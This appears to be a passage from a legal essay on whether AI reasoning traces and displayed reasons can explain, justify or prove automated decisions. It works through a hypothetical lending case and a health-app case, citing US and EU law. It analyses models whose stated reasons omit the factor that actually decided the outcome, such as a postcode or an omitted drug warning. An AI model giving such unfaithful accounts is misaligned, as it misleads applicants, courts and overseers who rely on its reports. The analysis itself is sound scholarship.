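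A 55-year-old applicant might learn from such an explanation that age contributed 40% to the refusal, or that a 50-year-old would have got the loan. Neither fact helps the applicant get a loan, but advice to cancel some credit cards might. Average weights can also confuse people. Income may carry half the weight across all of a model's decisions even though credit history decided a particular applicant's case. In earlier research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw passages that an AI had marked as important didn't know how to interpret them. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because companies formally comply with the law while consumers learn nothing they can use.

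Górski wants lenders to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a Polish court that hears an expert witness. The court rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it can't justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. He bases his position on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles consumers to an explanation of the processing's logic, significance and effects. He thinks this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring.

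He thinks a language model could write these justifications if it received the case data and the output of technical explanation tools. He worries that it would invent things, and is working on adding logical rules that describe how the scoring system behaves.

Displayed reasoning does well on Górski's main concern because Ana can read it. But he also objects that technical explanations may not be faithful to the model, and a fluent justification could make that problem worse. Ana has no reason to doubt "debt too high for income", whereas she would at least see that a table of weights is hard to interpret.

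Górski's position also relies on the causes of a decision more than his title suggests. He accepts that a technical explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which an applicant could use in court. He also cites EU guidelines that call for telling people which categories of data a decision uses and why they are relevant. A lender that followed them would have to disclose that it used Ana's postcode and defend doing so. He proposes a justification in addition to an explanation, so a text that gave only the justification wouldn't meet his proposal.

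### When an official adopts a model's reasons

Public authorities in the EU generally have to give reasons, partly so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. Pesch (2025) asks in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* whether a language model could write those reasons. In her example, someone applies for a building permit, a model drafts the whole decision, and an official checks the draft before issuing, changing or rejecting it.

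Pesch argues that the reasons in such a draft always differ from the reasons why the model generated it. "Always" is too strong, because there is evidence that some arithmetic traces are accurate. A draft might correctly state that a permit must be refused because the building is too close to its neighbour, even though the applicant's name or street triggered the refusal. If the authority issues the draft without meaningful human review, she concludes, it has not fulfilled its duty, because the text doesn't disclose which factors influenced the decision.

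Her conclusion changes if an official checks the draft properly. The official then adopts the reasons, even if they change nothing in the draft, and nobody needs to know how the model produced them, because the model's workings are "simply the reason for the decision being made faster".

This is convincing when a rule determines the answer. If a building must stand three metres from the boundary and the plans show two, refusal is correct whatever led the model to draft it. But Pesch points out that authorities often have discretion, so more than one outcome can be lawful. An official might then approve a well-argued refusal for one street and a well-argued permit for another, with neither draft mentioning the street. The official would have endorsed the reasons in both drafts, but the model would have determined which reasons the official saw in each case.

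A lender can easily give a reason that is not the real one, because it could reasonably refuse an applicant for her debts or accept her because she earns enough to repay them. An employee who reads one competent argument at a time may agree with each and never notice that the outcomes correlate with applicants' postcodes.

Officials also have to genuinely adopt the reasons they sign. Pesch concedes that they will be tempted to sign without reading carefully, that convincing reasons may increase the temptation, and that outsiders will struggle to tell a reviewed decision from an automatic one. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, one of Górski's examples, American courts tolerated a secret formula for predicting reoffending because the decision had a separate rationale. By contrast, officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, another of Górski's examples, relied on opaque risk scores simply because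 the "computer said so".

### US lenders have to name the actual factors

American credit law gives lenders less freedom to substitute one good reason for another. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which resembles the GDPR's "actually applied" standard. If a scoring system counted the age of an applicant's car against them, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to credit. The lender may not leave out any principal reason.

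A passage quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives two purposes for this requirement: lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants will learn where their credit falls short. A stated reason that played no part in the decision would serve neither purpose, even if it were a sound reason.

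The requirement is still weaker than faithfulness. According to the CFPB, lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An American lender could probably comply by telling Ana "postcode; debt relative to income".

The commentary also describes how lenders can identify the principal reasons. One method compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose that Ana's lender used an old-fashioned scorecard with a pass mark of 74:

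| Factor | Ana's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Debt relative to income | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 26 | 20 | None |

Ana scores 59 points and fails. Her largest shortfall is on postcode, so the lender has to name it. An average postcode would raise her score to 75, enough to pass, but average debts would raise it only to 65, and she would still fail.

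A reasoning model doesn't assign points, so a lender using one has no such table to consult. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but nobody has shown that copying reasons from a trace is one of them.

Nor would an employee's approval necessarily fix a wrong reason. Where a lender combines scoring with human judgement, the commentary requires reasons from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be scored factors. If the score was borderline and a person then refused the application, they must come from both stages. By analogy, an employee who merely confirmed the model's refusal of Ana could not replace the model's factors with better ones, as an official arguably could in Pesch's example. (The commentary addresses scorecards and human reviewers, and doesn't mention reasoning models.)

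### The circulars and their withdrawal

The bureau once applied these rules to AI explicitly. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on complex algorithms, the CFPB told lenders to give specific reasons even if their models were too opaque for them to identify any, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders using AI could tick a reason on its sample form only if that reason was specific and accurate. One reason on the form, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", is almost exactly what Ana's screen displays.

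The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The requirement they interpreted remains in force, so the words "accurately describe" would still count against a lender that claimed its model was too complex to explain. But the lender could no longer expect the bureau to cite a circular rejecting that excuse.

A change to US lending rules makes the real reason more important and harder to establish. Under Regulation B's old "effects test", a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Using postcodes could have this effect, since they can stand in for race. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test on the ground that the Act doesn't authorise it. Opponents told the bureau that lenders' growing use of AI made the test especially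 important. Supporters replied that the law would still protect people against lenders who intentionally used a proxy for race.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using the effects test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence would have to show why a lender refused people. If the model used postcodes as a proxy without anyone at the lender knowing, there might be no intention to find. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. The April rule did not change the requirement to give applicants accurate reasons.

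### Contrived reasons and pretexts

American administrative law also limits how far an agency's stated justification, even a good one, can depart from the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure. His staff had first asked officials who had nothing to do with that Act to request the question, and only later got a request from the Justice Department.

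The Court found that the evidence could have supported Ross's decision, but rejected his explanation by five votes to four because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". The majority said the duty to explain exists so that courts and the public can scrutinise genuine reasons. It also accepted that a decision can be valid even if the official had additional, unstated reasons for it.

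A court can therefore uphold a decision when the explanation given for it is incomplete, but not when it is invented. If Ana's lender were a public agency under the same law, it would have a stronger case if the model had weighed both debt and postcode than if it had ignored debt. The analogy is limited, because the Court was concerned with officials who had made up a reason, whereas a model can give a false explanation without anyone intending to mislead.

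In discrimination cases, a jury that disbelieves an employer's explanation may also infer that the employer is hiding discrimination. The Supreme Court held this in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age discrimination case. It had already held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) that the jury doesn't have to draw that inference. An employer may lie for another reason, such as embarrassment.

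Displayed reasoning could weaken this inference. A manager who gives a false reason for firing someone usually knows the real one, so the falsehood suggests concealment. A lender that passes on a model's false reason may sincerely believe it, and so have an innocent explanation. Ana would then lose evidence that she might have had if a loan officer had given the same reason.

### What each purpose needs

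A court reviewing whether a single decision was lawful may need only a sound justification. If the law prohibited loans to anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, and Ana's would come to 55%, the lender would have to refuse her. The court could confirm this from her payslips. The AI's reasoning trace would add nothing, and an unfaithful one would do little harm.

If Ana wants to apply again, she needs to know what would get her approved, and a reason that justifies the refusal may not tell her. In the scorecard example, "debt too high for income" would have been a reasonable justification, but she could spend a year bringing her debts down to the average level and still fail by nine points.

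Detecting discrimination requires knowing what caused the decision, and usually comparing it with other cases. A good argument for refusing Ana can't show that the lender accepts people from elsewhere with the same finances. Pesch proposes submitting the same permit application under a German name and then an Arabic one to see whether the outcome changes. She relies on this test because a decision that sounds lawful can conceal bias.

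Engineers repairing a fault also need to know the real cause. Suppose the lender's software sent the model Ana's annual debt payments labelled as monthly ones. The stated reason, "Debt too high for income", would help the engineers find the mislabelled figure. But if the fault were that her postcode had driven the decision, engineers who relied on the same reason would adjust how the model treats debt and leave the fault in place.

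The case for justification is therefore strongest when courts and tribunals review whether the law and the facts support a single decision, which is the kind of review they do most often. The case doesn't extend to Ana's main complaint, which is about the postcode.

### Are people bound by their reasons in a way that models aren't?

A reason can also matter because giving it partly commits the speaker to applying it later. Consider a loan officer who tells Ana that her debts are too high. If the next applicant has the same debts and gets a loan, a manager can ask the officer to explain the difference. The officer may find an explanation, correct one of the decisions, or have to admit that debt wasn't the real reason. This pressure can lead the officer to follow the stated reason in later decisions, even if it wasn't the real reason for Ana's.

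The law holds public authorities to a version of this commitment, requiring them to treat similar cases alike unless they can justify a difference. Pesch explains that they may change their practice if the change is planned rather than random. She notes that general-purpose models often give different outputs for the same input, and that these sometimes differ in meaning. Refusing Ana today because of her debts doesn't bind a model to refuse a similar applicant tomorrow. If someone asks about the discrepancy, the model's reply is another post-hoc explanation, and even a reply that admits the inconsistency won't ordinarily change how the model handles the next file.

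People aren't consistent either. Two loan officers may disagree about Ana, and one officer may decide differently before and after lunch. A model has some advantages. Pesch mentions settings that make outputs more repeatable, and a lender can test a model by running the same file a hundred times, which would be impractical with an employee.

The lender has to answer for the decision, and it can commit itself to the reason it gives. It could write a debt limit into its policy, instruct the model to apply it, and have staff investigate whenever the model departs from it. "Debt too high for income" would then commit the lender to either refusing people with the same debts in every postcode or approving Ana. If the lender kept that commitment, the stated reason would become the real one in later cases, even if something else had led the model to refuse Ana. But Ana can't check whether the lender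 is keeping it, because that requires comparing applicants' files and she has only her own.

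## What can a reasoning trace prove in court?

Ana has only her own file, but a court could order the lender to hand over other files. If she sued, her lawyers would probably also ask for the raw trace behind "debt too high for income". They would have to obtain it, persuade the court to admit it, and convince a judge or jury that it shows something about the refusal. American courts have ruled on related material, mostly users' prompts to AI systems and logs of the outputs. No court appears to have ruled yet on a reasoning trace as evidence of why a system acted.

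### Can a claimant obtain the trace?

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The material must be relevant, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case.

The closest ruling comes from a lawsuit against Shell by the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, over a fuel terminal in New Haven. An assistant to the foundation's expert witness, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for her. Oreskes testified that she used AI "as a sieve", according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts because they were part of the expert's method. The law firm Dechert thinks this was the first federal decision to require that of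 an expert witness.

The order was on hold while the foundation contested it. In November, District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld it in full and added a second ground: prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, which her report has to disclose. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply. (The case is now called *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*.)

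This ruling helps someone like Ana only a little, because it relies on rules about expert witnesses and covers what people typed rather than what the model wrote. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so there was no separate trace to ask for. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts either, and a party can't disclose text that no longer exists. Ana will have the same problem if the lender's software deletes each trace once the model has answered.

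Courts also consider who wrote a prompt and why. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes how courts in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* protected lawyers' prompts because they reveal the lawyers' thinking. In *United States v. Heppner*, the court refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with a public chatbot on his own initiative.

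Ana's trace would probably get no such protection, because the lender's system generated it in the ordinary course of business, before any dispute. But if the lender's lawyers, preparing for trial, resubmitted her application with a different postcode and the model approved it, they could probably withhold both the prompt and the result. Ana would then see the trace, which may not mention her postcode, but not the test showing that the postcode affected the decision.

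The largest dispute over AI logs is in the copyright cases that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted users' conversations, which could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the court told OpenAI in 2025 to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege". ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial on AI evidence, reports that a narrower, negotiated arrangement later replaced the order. In January 2026 the district judge upheld a further order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Courts are evidently willing to order very large disclosures,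 at least from a defendant. But these records contained users' prompts and the model's answers, with no hidden reasoning.

Most claimants have fewer resources than The New York Times. Cen and colleagues reviewed cases about AI and other automated systems and found that many claimants couldn't justify a request for evidence without already having some, while the company didn't have to provide any until they justified the request. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

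One of its examples is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. Courts declined to order disclosure of the program's source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where someone sought it. One exception was *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which the defence could point to problems with a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

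Ana also needs grounds for suspecting her postcode before a court will order the lender to open its files, and the displayed reason gives her none. The displayed reason could even weaken her request. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought that published descriptions of TrueAllele's method weakened the defendant's claim to need the code. A lender might similarly argue that Ana needs nothing more because she already has the model's reasoning. If the court agreed, the displayed reasoning would have falsely reassured it as well as Ana.

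Defendants also argue that a person made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a dispute over a visa refusal, the government described its software as only an interface that presented applications to immigration officers. The court accepted this and did not order the government to disclose the officers' working notes or a risk indicator that the software could display. Ana's lender could make the same argument, since an employee confirms its refusals.

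### When the provider is outside the case

American discovery rules cover whatever is in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A lender that has only an encrypted copy of the trace can't read it and may have no contractual right to a readable version.

Ana could instead subpoena the provider for the trace. Cen and colleagues note that companies outside a case have stronger protections against compelled disclosure, which matters whenever an organisation buys its AI instead of building it. The provider could cite trade secrets, cost and other people's privacy. These objections would be stronger if she asked for a thousand applicants' traces, which is closer to what she would need to show a pattern. ComplexDiscovery also mentions the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what online services may disclose about their customers' communications.

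The trace may be gone by then. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and a provider that has never heard of Ana has no reason to anticipate hers. The lender and the provider may also delete their records on different schedules. Her lawyers can reduce this risk by asking both companies to preserve their records as soon as she suspects a problem.

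Cen and colleagues argue that courts can often substitute one form of access for another. If a provider has good reasons to protect one kind of material, a court might order documentation, samples of logs or supervised testing instead. This could be better for Ana, because running applications through the lender's system would probably reveal more about the postcode's role than the trace would.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

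Claimants in most European countries can't demand as much evidence from an opponent as claimants in the United States can. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, strengthens their position in claims about defective products. It expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive won't help Ana because it compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, and under its recitals, financial loss or discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. Another invented case shows how it could apply to traces. Ben takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a health app which painkiller to use. The app's reasoning model recommends ibuprofen, and he suffers serious bleeding. The raw trace contains the sentence "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin", but the answer leaves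 this out.

Under Article 9, Ben first has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. His question, the app's answer and his medical records would probably be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt, because the court can take measures to keep them confidential. The court can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

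Ben would normally have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Ben shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

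These rules put some pressure on providers that hide reasoning. If Ben sues only the app's maker, it can reply that it has only an encrypted file, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. But he can also sue the maker of a defective component, which probably includes the company that supplied the model. If the court ordered that company, which has the key, to disclose the trace and it refused, Ben would no longer have to prove a defect.

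Deleting traces might be safer for the company than refusing to disclose them, since a deleted trace is no longer at its disposal. Ben could still invoke the presumption for technically complex cases, but he would no longer have the sentence about warfarin as evidence.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims like Ana's. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in claims based on fault, including discrimination claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so Ana would have to rely on national procedure and on her rights under the GDPR and the AI Act.

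### Would a court admit it?

A party that offers a trace as evidence must first authenticate it. Under the US federal rules, the party must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the trace is what the party claims it is. For machine output, the party can describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives an accurate result. A qualified person can also authenticate some electronic records by certifying them in writing.

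How hard it is to authenticate a trace depends on what the party claims it is. If Ben presents it as text that a particular model generated in response to his question, he needs evidence that the company's software records such text correctly. The record should also identify the model. ComplexDiscovery proposes, for debate, that output without a recorded model version is unauthenticated. But if Ben presents the trace as an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, he arguably has to show that it is faithful, which is difficult given the results of the hint tests. If he presents a reasoning summary instead, he would also have to show that it accurately represents the trace.

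At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order that directly tests how to authenticate the log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Such a log should be easier to authenticate than a reasoning trace because, if it records that the agent sent an email, for example, someone can look for the email.

The next obstacle would normally be the rule against hearsay, which excludes many out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Courts distrust such statements partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, and a model isn't a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay. The marker and coordinates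 would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled the marker by hand.

A trace should be exempt from the hearsay rule for the same reason. This is odd, because nobody can cross-examine a trace either, and a language model can generate false statements unlike the errors in a map coordinate. Even so, if Ana's trace repeats a credit agency employee's claim that she missed a payment, that claim may still be hearsay.

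Ana could more easily use the single line on her screen. If the lender gave it to her as the reason for the refusal, she could offer it as the lender's own statement, since the hearsay rule doesn't stop a party from using an opponent's statements against that opponent. She could then hold the lender to that reason and look for applicants it accepted who had similar debts.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, identifies a different gap. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that it is reliable, but no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying to what a chatbot concluded. In the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. He proposes closing the gap through the hearsay rule.

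The federal judiciary's committee on evidence had tried another solution, proposed Rule 707. According to the draft quoted by Law360, the rule would have applied to machine-generated evidence "offered without an expert witness" if the same evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony when given by a witness. The party offering the evidence would have had to show that it was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would have exempted basic scientific instruments.

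The draft rule drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Critics called it overbroad or premature, Lexvisio (2026) reports, and the Justice Department argued that the existing rule on experts already covered AI evidence, according to the law firm Proskauer. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Its prospects have since worsened, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

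Rule 707 would probably have had little effect on Ben's case anyway. It concerned AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, and Ben would be offering the trace to show what the company's product wrote. It might have applied if Ana's lender had offered the trace to prove that her debts made her a bad risk.

### What does the text show?

Ben's lawyers would present the trace as a record the model generated at the time, before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit, unlike the explanation the company prepared afterwards. The trace also names the risk that injured him. If a nurse had written the same sentence in her notes and then handed him ibuprofen, a jury would conclude that she knew about the danger.

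The company would reply that a model isn't a nurse. It would cite the hint tests to argue that the trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer. It would add that nobody at the company had read the trace.

The company's objection is correct, but it applies only where Ben's proof depends on the trace being faithful. Some of the facts he might want to prove don't require that.

| What a party wants to prove | Must the trace be faithful? | How much does the trace help? |
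|---|---|---|
| The system could have warned Ben | No | A lot, because it generated the warning |
| The company could have caught the omission | No | A lot, if software can scan traces |
| The company knew about the danger | No | A little, unless someone saw this trace or similar ones |
| A factor in the trace led to the answer | Yes | Somewhat, if other evidence supports it |
| A factor missing from the trace played no part | Yes, and complete | Very little |

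In Ben's case, the second row may be the most useful. Providers already use other models to check traces for misbehaviour. His lawyers could ask why the company didn't compare the risks named in the trace with those in the answer. The company couldn't avoid that question by arguing that traces are unfaithful.

The last two rows matter more to Ana. A mention of her postcode would be much stronger evidence that it decided her case than the lack of a mention would be that it didn't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the postcode was decisive, and that traces mention the postcode in 25% of cases where it was decisive and 2% of cases where it wasn't. If Ana's trace mentions it, the probability that it was decisive rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.02), or about 93%. If her trace doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to 0.75 / (0.75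 + 0.98), or about 43%.

A reasoning trace that discusses only debt is weak proof that a lender ignored postcodes. A trace that mentions the postcode may also prove nothing about its influence, because a model that routinely lists every field on the form will name the postcode whether or not it matters. Without testing a particular lender's system, nobody is likely to know how often it mentions postcodes when they affect its decisions and when they don't, and each side's expert would probably dispute the other's figures.

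How a company designs its records also affects what they can show. In a practice essay, ComplexDiscovery's tutorial argues that an AI agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence, because the operator decides in advance what to record. For example, a log might name the employee who approved a decision but not record how long the employee looked at it. After an imaginary tutor challenges the essay, the tutorial drops the suggestion that companies design logs this way on purpose, but keeps the advice that lawyers should ask how the record was designed as well as what it contains. For displayed reasoning, this would mean asking for the instructions given to the summarising model and for details of any training that rewarded presentable traces.

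### Intention and objective standards

Ben's lawyers have reasons to avoid arguing that the model knew about the danger, even though the law often treats people who knowingly cause harm more severely. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs, at least current ones, don't have intentions as people do. They also argue that if liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by letting software do what an employee would otherwise have done.

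Ayres and Balkin would instead judge AI by objective standards, which depend on an actor's behavior rather than its state of mind. The law already uses such standards when it presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, requires them to take reasonable care, or holds them liable regardless of care. For AI, these standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems.

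Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American law often protects people who make a false statement about a public figure unless they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true, because fear of lawsuits might otherwise discourage public debate. A program has no freedom of speech to protect and can't be discouraged by fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin think a defectively designed product is a better comparison than a careless journalist.

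On this approach, Ben would argue that a reasonable company would not have released a health app that recommends ibuprofen to people who take warfarin. He wouldn't have to prove anything about the model's state of mind. The trace would still be useful as evidence that a precaution was available, and it would hardly matter whether the trace was faithful.

The approach works less well for Ana in the United States. Since regulators removed the effects test from the federal lending rules in 2026, those rules have focused on intentional discrimination. An objective standard would suit her case, but judges can't substitute one where the law requires intent. The trace can't establish the lender's intent either. It could help indirectly if the lender's staff had received many traces that mentioned postcodes and had changed nothing, because that would be evidence of what they knew.

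In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) try to keep the law's mental concepts by finding substitutes for them in AI systems. They would treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They want to use these features as evidence about the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped the system, not to make AI a legal person.

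In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of who and what caused each step, attach the three kinds of evidence to it, and use it to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. They apply the method to five situations, including biased hiring and housing discrimination.

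Treating a trace that mentions a danger as evidence of foresight would be risky without further proof, even though it would look like good evidence under this method. The trace may be unfaithful, and a prediction by the model isn't a prediction by the company. Evidence about safety features is more reliable. Ben's lawyers can use documents and witnesses to establish whether his app had a filter for drug interactions and, if it didn't, who decided to release it without one.

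### Do providers have to warn users that traces can be unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues worry that developers could avoid responsibility once everyone knows that traces can be unfaithful. A developer might disclaim liability for a misleading trace, much as chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes. The researchers argue that this knowledge should make responsibility harder to avoid, because unfaithfulness is now a foreseeable risk. Providers therefore have to respond to it, for example by telling users about it and by developing models with more faithful traces.

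Barez and colleagues cite the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice as the basis for these obligations. This overstates the current law, since the Act's rules on instructions don't apply yet and the Code is voluntary. They leave a full account of liability to future research.

American product liability law offers a more direct basis. Under the widely cited Restatement of that law, a product can be defective if it poses a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced. Providers would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, since Anthropic's researchers published a paper on it in 2025. But courts haven't settled how far product liability law covers software, and a claimant would also have to show that the missing warning caused the harm. Ben couldn't show that, because he never saw the trace. An injured patient would have a better case if their doctor had checked a diagnosis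 by reading a model's reasoning and missed a factor that the reasoning left out.

The warning would also have to be specific. "AI can make mistakes" warns readers that an answer may be wrong, but not that the reasoning shown with it may omit the factor that determined the answer. Even a specific warning might not prevent much harm, since readers in experiments often missed omissions when asked to look for errors.

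A warning would, however, affect who has to pay. A lender that had received a clear one could hardly claim it believed the text was complete when it passed on "debt too high for income". That would help Ana's case against the lender, but also help the provider argue that the lender was at fault. In the EU, a warning gives providers less protection, since the recitals of the Product Liability Directive rule out treating an otherwise defective product as safe because it carries a warning.

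### Whom would a jury blame?

The law doesn't allow a company to pass the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal declined to treat the airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline. In discrimination claims about automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm, such as a faked kidnapping or a loss of data. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and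 asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that fault, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift.

A small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000, and a juror assigns 20% of the fault to the AI, 60% to the company, 20% to the user and none to the victim. If the juror can no longer assign fault to the AI and moves 5 of its 20 percentage points to the victim, the victim would lose $5,000 of the compensation in most American states. In the few states that still bar compensation for any victim who is slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing.

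In a final round, the researchers explained rules like these and showed participants how their percentages translated into money. Few then moved their figures across a threshold that would change the outcome, and those who did gave other reasons for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full compensation from any careless deployer or user. That would help when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victim.

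The participants read short stories online and didn't discuss them with other jurors. None of them saw displayed reasoning, so the experiment can't show how a trace would affect a verdict. A line such as "I should mention the bleeding risk, but the user wants a short answer" might lead jurors to blame the model more, and some of that blame might move to Ben for wanting a short answer. It might just as easily make them angrier at a company that had the warning in its own records. American judges can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and the company would probably argue that first-person text invites jurors to treat the model as a person who knew of the risk.

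## How can a stated reason be checked?

The lender can check the reason "debt too high for income" by changing one detail in Ana's file, running the file again and seeing whether the decision changes. This counterfactual test requires access to the system that made the decision, but not to the raw trace. Other checks can reveal things this one misses, but most need access that only the provider has.

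### Changing the postcode

So far, the model has refused Ana every time it ran her file with her own postcode. Real models are less consistent because they usually choose each token partly at random, so a single run with each postcode would prove little. Suppose instead that the lender runs her file 200 times as it stands and 200 times with another postcode. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

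| | Runs | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's postcode | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| Another postcode | 200 | 82 | 41% |

Ana's postcode raises the refusal rate by 21 percentage points, or about 42 extra refusals in 200 runs. So at least 42 or so of the 124 refusals depend on her postcode. The number would be higher if her postcode also turned some refusals into approvals. If it did that in 10 runs, it would have to turn approvals into refusals in 52 to produce the same difference.

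Suppose only 4 of the 124 displayed reasons mention the postcode. Even if all four belong to refusals that depended on it, the reasons for at least 38 other refusals omit a factor that affected the decision.

The results could differ somewhat by chance if the lender repeated the test. A standard 95% interval for the effect runs from about 11 to 31 points. Even at the low end, the displayed reasons would be far from complete, because about 23 refusals would depend on the postcode and the reasons given for at least 19 of them would omit it.

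The lender can test the stated reason in the same way. If it lowered Ana's debts by €4,000, left her postcode unchanged and got 70 refusals in 200 runs, debt would also affect the decision, and the stated reason would be merely incomplete.

The test shows that the system uses the postcode and that its displayed reasons rarely mention it. But it can't identify which of the 124 refusals make up the 42, because 42 is just the difference between two totals. All 124 came from the same file with the same postcode, and nearly all display a reason that doesn't mention it. To find out whether a particular refusal depended on the postcode, the lender would have to repeat that run with the same random choices and only the postcode changed. Reusing the same random numbers wouldn't quite achieve this. A different postcode changes the probability of each token, and once the two texts diverge, the same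 random number can select a different token for reasons that have little to do with the postcode.

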